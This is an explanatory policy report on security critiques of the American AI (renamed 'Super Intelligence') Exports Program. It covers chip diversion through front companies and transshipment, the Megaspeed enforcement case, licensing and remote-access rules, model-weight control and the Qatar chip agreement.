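# Security and Safety Critiques of the American AI Exports Program

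## What the Program does and who decides

The American AI Exports Program is a US Commerce Department scheme for promoting American artificial intelligence abroad. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. Commerce selects the packages it judges to be in the national interest, and US officials then offer them to foreign governments and firms. President Donald Trump created the Program by executive order in July 2025, and Commerce selected the first 33 packages in November 2026.

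On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Newer documents therefore call the Program the American SI Exports Program.

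### Chips, weights and licenses

Most of the security debate concerns advanced chips and model weights. An advanced AI chip is a processor built for the vast amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers, first to train a model and then to run it for users, so a government or company's chip supply limits how capable a model it can build and how widely it can use one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published on 19 November 2026, gives the US government's reasons for concern, which include more effective weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

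Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who copies them and has the chips to run them can use the model without the developer's permission or supervision.

The government's main tool for controlling such items is the export license, which the International Trade Administration's *Export Controls* defines as a document authorizing a specific export transaction, including technology transfers. Most American exports need no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes licensing decisions for "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. Whether an item needs a license depends on its technical characteristics, destination, use and user, so an exporter may need a license to ship a chip to one country but not to another. Advanced AI chips already need a license when the recipient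 or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, a list that includes China.

### From the order to the menu

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Its stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. The order required Commerce to set up the Program within 90 days and to seek proposals from "industry-led consortia", each offering a complete set of AI technology, or "full stack".

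Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the focus on a full stack at a public event. He said that foreign governments, especially poorer ones, often struggle to navigate the American industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell ready-to-use packages. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, relates this argument and adds a possible security advantage. If American chips abroad run only American models for applications agreed in advance, there is much less room for diversion, the movement of chips to users or uses that the export rules forbid. The size of that advantage depends on whether buyers take the whole stack, which the rules Commerce later wrote do not require.

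In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that runs the Program, published a request for information in the Federal Register. It asked the public 28 questions, with responses due by 28 November, and received 238 comments. Several questions directly concerned security. ITA asked whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries or companies, what conditions beyond existing law consortia should meet in return for federal support, and how to keep the Program's activities within the export control rules.

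The call for proposals followed on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. It covered "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer a full package without a particular customer in view. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 designated packages, which go on what it calls a "menu" for foreign buyers. The 33 packages have only 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, because several companies lead more than one consortium, as the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) noted.

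*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these packages, led by the software company Salesforce, which runs on the company's own cloud system on US infrastructure. It combines data-management software with AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other developers. Such a package raises questions about data and access to models more than about smuggled hardware, so the critiques of the Program do not apply equally to all 33 packages.

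A second route, for "on-demand" consortia, opened to applicants on 30 November 2026. These consortia form around one foreign deal and supply only the layers of technology it requires. A company that wants to sell only a data center full of chips could in principle apply this way.

### What goes into a package

The call for proposals, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), lists five layers:

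1. hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, data storage, networking and cloud services;
2. data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the data that models use;
3. AI models and systems;
4. security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, agriculture, finance or defense.

A pre-set consortium must cover all five layers, though an individual buyer may take only some of them. One company, the "anchor member", leads the consortium and answers for it to Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and an American subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify. The firm that provides the largest share of each layer by value must also be a member.

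The rules on American content and ownership are looser than the phrase "American stack" might suggest. Commerce presumes that a package meets its US content test if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is American. Meeting that threshold does not guarantee designation, and Commerce may still designate a package that falls short. For AI models, American persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the intellectual property. Models with openly published weights can also qualify through an American company that deploys, secures and supports them, as long as the original developer is not from a "country of concern".

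That last term comes from the defense authorization act for 2026 and covers China and other countries. A firm that is based in such a country, or whose majority owners are, may not be a member, subcontractor or local partner of any consortium. For hardware, though, the call requires consortia to disclose any product or service that such a firm provides. This requirement would make little sense if all components from those countries were banned, so the rule seems to leave Commerce some discretion over purchased parts.

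Companies from other foreign countries may join. In exceptional cases, Commerce can accept a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" as the main hardware supplier or the AI model provider, but only in a package for that company's home country.

### What designation brings

A designated package may receive one or more forms of help. American diplomats and trade officials can introduce the consortium to foreign governments, argue for it in specific deals and present it at official events. License applications linked to the package can get priority review. Officials can also refer the consortium to federal lenders and insurers and coordinate its case among agencies.

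The executive order names direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as the financial tools. IAPS calculated that the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, had room for about $100 billion more in loans, and that the US International Development Finance Corporation had about $11 billion available. IAPS judged that even if both agencies spent all of it on AI, the total financing available to American companies would not rise by much. Speed may matter more to exporters than money, and IAPS counted faster licensing among the most valuable things the Program could offer.

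Designation does not guarantee an export license, a loan, diplomatic backing or a sale. A consortium whose chips need a license must still apply to BIS for each transaction. Under the call, the application gets priority only "as permitted by law and agency procedure". On paper, designation changes the application's place in the queue but not the legal test. Critics and defenders of the Program disagree about whether the test can stay the same in practice once one part of the government has publicly backed the deal.

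### Two offices under one Secretary

That disagreement depends on how Commerce divides its export work between ITA and BIS. ITA helps American companies sell abroad. It drafted the call and runs the Program, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes its new center as the main national gateway for exporting American AI. BIS writes the export control rules, grants or refuses licenses and enforces compliance, all to stop exports that should not go ahead. Executive Order 14320 mentions BIS once, as a source of guidance that proposals must follow.

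Both offices report to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, who makes the final decision on every designation. Lutnick must consult the Departments of State, Energy and Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the order does not give any of them a veto.

The Secretary has wide discretion. Commerce bases each designation on a "national interest determination", uses no fixed scoring formula and may weigh its considerations, including security, differently from one proposal to the next. The call names no priority countries. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) criticized the call for explaining its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. The article's main concern, a commercial and strategic one, was that Washington would take credit for deals that companies were going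 to close anyway. But vague criteria also matter for security, because outsiders cannot tell how heavily Commerce weighed a risky destination in its decision.

Under the call, a proposal generally has a stronger case where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. This gives one hint about destinations, since such buyers are more likely to be in countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing than among the closest US allies.

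A pre-set consortium need not name a buyer when it applies, so Commerce can designate the package before anyone knows who will use it. BIS reviews the customer later if the transaction needs a license. If no license is needed, the exporter is responsible for establishing that and for looking into how the customer will use the product.

### Neighboring policies

The Gulf chip agreements, which news coverage often conflates with the Program, are deals between governments. They fix a country, a ceiling on quantity and a set of security terms, none of which designation under the Program does. On 23 November 2026, for example, Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department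 Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists physical-access, remote-access and know-your-customer requirements, with BIS monitoring compliance. The Program and the agreements are still related. IAPS read the executive order as an attempt to generalize the approach of the May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the call does not prevent a designated consortium from selling in the Gulf.

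Sales of American chips to China are also separate from the Program. BIS decides on them through its licensing rules, while Commerce intends the Program's packages for "allies and partners". Someone can consistently favor one policy and oppose the other. China enters the debate about the Program indirectly, because chips or computing power sold to a third country could end up serving Chinese users.

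The Program also differs from the AI Diffusion Rule, to which commentators often compare it. BIS issued that rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with compliance due from 15 May 2025, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explained. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

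That November rule also added controls on remote access to chips and on shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion. BIS issued it on 16 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Commerce thus widened its promotion of AI exports on the same day that it tightened its controls on them.

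### The security critiques

Critics concerned about diversion argue that the Program will push more chips abroad under the authority of the Commerce Department, which Senator Maria Cantwell accused in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) of already failing to enforce its own controls. Critics concerned about partners argue that even lawful sales may give governments and companies that Washington does not fully trust the means to train, run or copy frontier AI, and that the United States could not easily take those means back. Critics of the security requirements argue that Commerce asks exporters to describe their precautions but requires too few specific ones in exchange for public support.

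## The argument that export promotion feeds chip diversion

Diversion includes smuggling, but it also covers chips that leave the United States lawfully. A company in Southeast Asia might legally buy servers full of American chips, run them for a year and then sell them to a Chinese firm that could never have obtained a license.

Most known diversion cases lead to China. The license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers has covered their operations in other countries since November 2023, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A buyer without a license therefore has to hide either its identity or the chips' final destination.

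### How chips reach forbidden users

A front company hides the real buyer by registering in a country that can receive chips freely, showing local owners on paper and ordering as if for itself. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relates an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

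In resale, the first buyer, which may be genuine, takes delivery and then sells the chips to a middleman, who finds a Chinese customer. In 2025, the Financial Times traced such a market using sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. It found that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Some apparently arrived already installed in server racks.

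Transshipment conceals the destination by sending goods through a third country, often with new paperwork for the onward journey. CSIS names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as important hubs. One shipment can involve all of these methods, for example when a front company in one country buys the servers and a reseller in another sends them on.

Some Chinese institutions may be able to obtain restricted Nvidia chips without doing much to hide their identity. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, compared Chinese government records with corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data. It identified three pathways by which the chips probably reach Chinese users. In one of them, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

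*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data center chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

The low end of that range is the best supported. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the documented amount equals roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of China's total computing power at the median estimate,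 a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

### Four premises

The argument that the Program will add to this flow has four premises:

1. Promotion will send more chips to places where diversion is likely.
2. Sellers lose sight of hardware once they have sold it.
3. Enforcement cannot keep up with the trade.
4. Priority review of license applications will shorten scrutiny.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that the Program increases chip exports. If the Program only puts a government label on sales that companies would have made anyway, it adds no chips for anyone to divert. Just Security's complaint that Washington will take credit for such sales is therefore hard to combine with a fear of diversion, since both problems cannot be large for the same deals.

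Nobody has publicly traced diverted chips to a designated package, but this is weak evidence of safety because Commerce named the first packages only on 16 November 2026. All the estimates and cases so far concern ordinary commercial sales, so they can show how easily chips are diverted but not whether the Program increases diversion.

### More chips in riskier places

The call for proposals already favors deals with undecided buyers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the Program, urged Commerce to go further by concentrating financing and other help on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and not subsidizing places like the European Union where American companies already do well. In November 2026 BIS named Brazil and Indonesia among five countries with an elevated risk of diversion. Promotion would therefore make the most difference in some of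 the markets where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion.

The number of extra chips that would go there is much less certain. Malaysia, another of the five, has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and the Program had no packages to offer for almost all of that time. Part of the boom came from Chinese firms renting computing power, which American rules then allowed. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built under the new rules. One unnamed source is weak evidence for a figure that large, but the estimate is consistent with strong Chinese demand close to American hardware in the region.

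Cloud packages such as Salesforce's carry little risk of chip diversion, because the buyer receives no chips to resell. The first premise is most plausible for packages that transfer ownership of servers to a foreign company in a contested market.

### Losing sight of the hardware

IFP supports the Program but concedes the second premise for direct sales, which it says surrender "both visibility and control" as soon as the hardware crosses a border. It therefore favors cloud services that American companies operate, whether in the buyer's country or elsewhere. An American operator can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the chips and cut off access. It also keeps possession of the servers, so nobody else can lawfully sell them.

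The government of Malaysia, which imports the chips, has described the same problem. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce American controls because it did not know who was importing the chips. He asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian regulators and customs officials lack complete records of Nvidia's local data center customers. With a list, they could track shipments through a public registry and check that nobody had sent the chips onward.

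His request shows that the host government is poorly informed, but not that Nvidia or its distributors are, since a seller normally knows its first customer. Sellers tend not to know who buys the chips at the second or third sale, which is where resale and transshipment take place.

A different reply to the second premise draws on IAPS, which argues that chips are harder to divert when they run only American models for agreed applications. Removing servers that run a hospital system or a tax office would make the service fail, and the American companies that maintain the software would probably notice.

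But the reply depends on the infrastructure being used only for a fixed list of applications. IAPS itself was unsure whether a consortium could use its capacity for other purposes, and thought such a restriction would be unusual for such general technology. Commerce's rules also allow a buyer to take the servers and decline the models, which would remove the feature that was supposed to prevent the hardware from being diverted.

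### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

The best-known test of enforcement is the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The US government has confirmed that it is investigating. It has not said publicly that diversion took place, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

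The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

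Press accounts give different reasons for a halt in Commerce's part of the work. The New York Times reported that the Commerce inquiry halted suddenly after months of work. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), which excerpts that report, links the halt to Nvidia in its headline. EconoTimes attributed the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Both could be true, since a company can lobby against an inquiry that prosecutors also want to take over. The joint statement mentions neither a halt nor an intervention by Nvidia, though it says the two departments wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. The claim that commercial pressure slowed the case remains an allegation.

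The United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of their involvement in diversion. That was 17 months after the inspection and about two years after the investigation began. The delay shows how long a suspected diverter can stay off the list that warns other exporters, but it does not by itself prove neglect, because investigators sometimes hold back public measures to protect a criminal case.

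Commerce and Justice point to their wider record. Since Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments also say that monetary penalties across all export control cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. These figures show enforcement activity but don't establish whether it is keeping up with smuggling. More charges may mean that agents are catching a larger share of smugglers or that there are more smugglers, and not all the charges may lead to convictions.

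CSIS judged in 2025 that BIS "lacks the scale, tools, and reach" to monitor chips through complex global supply chains. It recommended more investigators, officers posted to transshipment hubs and better analysis of trade data. CSIS gives no count of inspectors or of the shipments each would have to cover, so its judgment supports the third premise but doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Epoch AI's estimate is stronger support. If even 290,000 H100-equivalents got through by the end of 2025, enforcement was missing a great deal before the Program promoted any packages.

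Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, blamed policy more than capacity. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, they accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The later smuggling charges and Epoch AI's count make that claim hard to maintain, though they do not show that Nvidia knew of any particular diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after Commerce asked for its records, which shows that a manufacturer can act quickly once it has a reason to.

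On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Huang was due to testify before Congress that week. A stronger compliance program could catch suspicious buyers earlier than BIS can, because Nvidia sees orders before the government does. But the expansion is too new to have results, and Nvidia loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer.

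### Priority review and the five-country rule

Supporters' clearest reply is to the fourth premise. Designation does not grant a license, and BIS must still decide each application on its merits. Priority could mean that an official reviews the application sooner but just as carefully.

That holds as long as BIS has enough reviewers. If applications increase and staffing doesn't, promising some exporters faster review means less time for each application or a longer wait for everyone else. Reviewers would also know that their own Secretary had already found the package to be in the national interest. Neither pressure necessarily changes a decision, and there are no published review times or refusal rates for designated packages that would show whether either does.

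The November 2026 rule makes this premise more important because it greatly increased the number of sales that need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

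The rule exempts chips destined for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the exemption depends on who receives the chips and that the sender must report. An American seller therefore needs a license to sell servers to an Indonesian company, but an American cloud company can receive the same servers at its own data center in Indonesia without a license.

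Suppose an American consortium sells 1,000 servers to a Malaysian-owned data center in the state of Johor. Before 19 November 2026, the seller had to establish that neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. It could then ship without asking BIS. Designation would have brought diplomatic help and perhaps a loan, but priority review would have been worthless because the sale didn't need review.

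Since 19 November the seller must apply to BIS and wait. Officials can look into the buyer's ownership and plans before any server leaves, and they can refuse. The requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so the data center would generally need a license to sell the servers to another Malaysian company later. If the consortium has a designation, it can ask for priority. The outcome changes with the owner:

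| Owner of the Johor data center | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | No license | License |
| American company | No license | No license, but the sender must report the shipment |
| Chinese company | License | License |

These rows cover only server sales. A data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies now needs a separate license, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

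The license requirement should work best against front companies, since officials can look for the hidden owner before the chips ship. It does less to stop a real buyer who decides to sell to China after delivery. That sale was already illegal, and stopping it takes inspections or help from the host government. Malaysia has offered some help by telling the operators of its 117 data center projects to have no dealings with the seven blacklisted firms. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would not accept conditions that bar Chinese investment in Malaysia. Smugglers may also move to a country outside the five, and Commerce would then have to notice and add that country to the list.

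The rule also makes a Program designation more valuable than it was when companies applied for one, because it adds five countries where a license is required. IAPS predicted in 2025 that the Program would appeal most to companies selling into such countries. An exporter with priority could deliver to a Brazilian or Indonesian buyer while a rival's application was still pending.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents promotion and control as compatible, saying the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes and wants to prevent its misuse. The new license requirement gives Commerce a way to pursue both. Exporters now have a stronger reason to seek designation, so Commerce could ask for more in return, such as the customer checks and anti-smuggling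 measures that IFP recommended. If it asks for nothing more, priority in these five countries will mainly speed up the applications that BIS has just decided it needs to examine.

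## The argument that less trusted partners gain frontier capabilities

Some critics would object to parts of the Program even if every exported chip stayed where the exporter sent it, because they are concerned about lawful buyers. A foreign government or company that owns a large cluster of American chips can train and run models on it for its own purposes, or rent the capacity to someone else. The US government cannot easily take the hardware back if relations worsen.

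The argument assumes that the partner gains something it could not get elsewhere, that the partner or its customers might misuse it, and that the United States could not withdraw it. Whether those assumptions hold depends on what the partner receives.

### Computing power, model use and weights

Computing power is the most general-purpose resource a partner can gain. Whoever controls a large cluster can train a new model or run an existing one, including a Chinese one, without any American company's permission. The number of chips matters a great deal, since a few dozen can run a hospital's software but cannot train a frontier model.

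A customer that only uses a model sends requests and receives answers while the developer or a cloud company holds the weights. The developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, so the customer has the capability only as long as the developer provides it.

A partner that has the model's weights is not bound by those limits. It can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, and it can give copies to others. If it also owns the hardware, it can run the model without relying on anyone else.

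Export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, showed in mid-2026 how much control the US government keeps over models that stay on American-run servers. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government would lift the controls and that users would probably regain access once Commerce gave permission. Access could stop and restart because the users had never held the weights. An order from Commerce would not have disabled a copy held by a foreign partner.

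Export law no longer has a dedicated category for model weights. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule deleted the category when it rescinded the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which had created it. The deletion changed little in practice, but the 2026 rule formally dropped a control on models while tightening control over computing power.

### One cluster under three arrangements

Suppose 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips are in a country that is friendly with the United States but not a close ally. The rows below describe the same chips in the same building and differ only in the owner or the customer.

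| Arrangement | Who sees the customers | Who can cut them off | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company owns and runs the cluster as a cloud | The American operator | The American operator | The operator's staff, or an intruder |
| A foreign company owns the cluster and runs American models on it | The foreign owner | The foreign owner; the developer can only end updates and support | The foreign owner, unless technical protections stop it |
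| A foreign company owns the cluster and rents it to a company based in China | The foreign owner sees the tenant, and the tenant sees its own users | The foreign owner, by ending the lease | The tenant holds its own weights; American weights are exposed only if the cluster also stores them |

The US-operated cloud leaves Washington the most control, and IFP recommends it for countries that are not close American allies. That control is incomplete, because the host government can send police to the building and local staff may have physical access to the servers. If the servers were seized, an American operator could delete the weights remotely but would still lose the chips.

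When a foreign company owns the hardware, its access to a model's weights depends on where the model runs. If the company's users reach an American model over the internet, the weights never enter the country. If the developer installs the model on the company's machines, perhaps because a government requires its data to stay in the country, the company's administrators control the computers that hold the weights. Confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during processing, can make the weights harder to copy.

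A foreign owner can also drop the American model. IFP warns that hardware-only sales give Chinese competitors an opening to put their own software on American chips. The United States would then have supplied the computing power but lost its influence over how the buyer uses it.

In the simplest case, a Chinese company rents computing power that it could not lawfully buy and runs its own model on it, so no American weights are involved. The United States can influence the tenant only through the owner of the chips, mainly by threatening the owner's future supply.

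IFP reported that, as of 2025, American companies made more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States but directly operated only somewhat more than a quarter of the facilities.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance

The evidence on weapons concerns potential uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that companies can use this much computing power to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including developing more effective weapons of mass destruction. IFP favors the Program but cites the administration's AI Action Plan for the view that large quantities of advanced computing power could enable new military capabilities.

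The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, claimed in its public comment to the Commerce Department, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), that China relies on its foreign AI investments, particularly in the Gulf, to modernize its armed forces. If that is right, it directly ties a region that receives large numbers of American chips to a rival military. But FDD named no investments and gave no figures, so its claim is more a reason to investigate Gulf partners than a finding about them.

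The controls on Anthropic's models are the most concrete evidence for the concern about cyberattacks. Kelley and DiMolfetta describe the models as focused on cybersecurity, and a government does not usually stop an American company from serving its customers unless it is seriously worried. FDD adds that Chinese hackers have repeatedly targeted critical infrastructure, health care and industries close to the military. Those attacks establish a motive, but they don't show that the hackers used or needed computing power rented from an American partner.

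The concern about surveillance has the least official support. BIS does not list surveillance among its examples of misuse, and FDD treats it as a benefit, proposing that the United States share AI tools for reconnaissance, surveillance and monitoring with Japan and South Korea. The fear that a partner government will watch its own citizens is a human rights objection, which the export rules discussed here barely address. A US-operated cloud would help only if the operator were willing to refuse the host government's requests.

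### The new control on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could generally rent one in another country. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

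The November 2026 rule requires an exporter to get a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the list of countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will consider each application case by case.

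If a data center takes on such a customer after delivery, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must also obtain a license. The threshold is an aggregate of 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The 10,000-chip cluster above would be at about 13 times the threshold.

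The rule counts "linked data centers" together, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among connected sites. The customer could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators. That would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would interfere less with running many copies of a finished model.

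BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. It says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a tenant can use the same chips at other times to train a language model, so the exemption is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of what the tenant is running.

Data centers that already served such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

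The new restrictions apply based on where a data center's customers are headquartered, so a data center in Norway needs a license if it rents enough capacity to a Chinese company. Data centers that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain licenses. Stan reported both points correctly. Johnson misreported them, writing that the restrictions apply to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

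BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The rule's origin suggests that at least some of the pressure for tighter control came from outside Commerce, which runs the Program and promotes the exports.

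On 9 November, before the rule appeared, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, which still allowed Chinese customers to take nearly half. After the government released the rule's text, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

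By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Some data center owners who had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for such projects (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). These figures come from a few weeks of uncertainty and may include deals that companies later revive with a license, but they indicate that Chinese customers accounted for a good deal of the demand.

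Two gaps remain. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule requires licenses for exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

The control stops Chinese companies from gaining access to the chips through a data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. The larger gap, for this argument, is that it does not restrict what the partner's own government, army or intelligence service does with the chips, unless the partner is also on the embargo list.

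### Qatar as a test case

The agreement with Qatar of 23 November 2026 is separate from the Program and does not depend on designation, but it is the most useful recent example because it divides up to 300,000 chips between two kinds of operator. Data centers run by American companies will receive two-thirds of the chips, and QAI, Qatar's national AI company, will receive the rest.

American operators can see the customers using the larger share and cut them off. QAI's share is closer to the foreign-owned arrangements. If its chips are at least as powerful as H100s, QAI could exceed the remote-access rule's threshold by renting less than 1 percent of them to a Chinese company. Anyone checking compliance would therefore have to notice quite small tenants.

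The U.S. Department of Commerce summarized the security terms in two sentences. It called them "rigorous" and listed the areas they cover, but didn't say whether QAI may serve foreign customers, how often BIS will inspect its sites or how a breach would be penalized. The full agreement may include these details, but outsiders can't judge from the public summary whether the terms are as rigorous as Commerce claims.

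Commerce has agreed to authorize the chips through 2028, so it could presumably withhold later shipments if QAI broke the terms. That weakens the claim that the United States gives up all control at the point of sale. However, this leverage shrinks with each delivery, and the published terms cover who may gain access to the chips but don't address how the Qatari state may use them.

Gulf states had already been gaining easier access. In July 2026 the United States loosened its rules on exporting AI chips, certain military items and commercial satellites to the United Arab Emirates, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

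### Would China fill the gap?

Supporters of exports reply that refusing a sale would only send the customer to China. The partner would get its computing power anyway, American companies would lose the sale, and Washington would lose any influence it might have had over the data center. Executive Order 14320 reflects this reasoning, as it aims to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. IFP likewise describes a temporary window in which the United States can persuade countries to adopt its technology before they adopt China's.

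For very large clusters, the available estimates count against the reply. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal purchases and its own production. If the chips promised to Qatar are at least H100-class, matching that one agreement would have taken at least a quarter of that total, when Chinese developers wanted every chip they could find.

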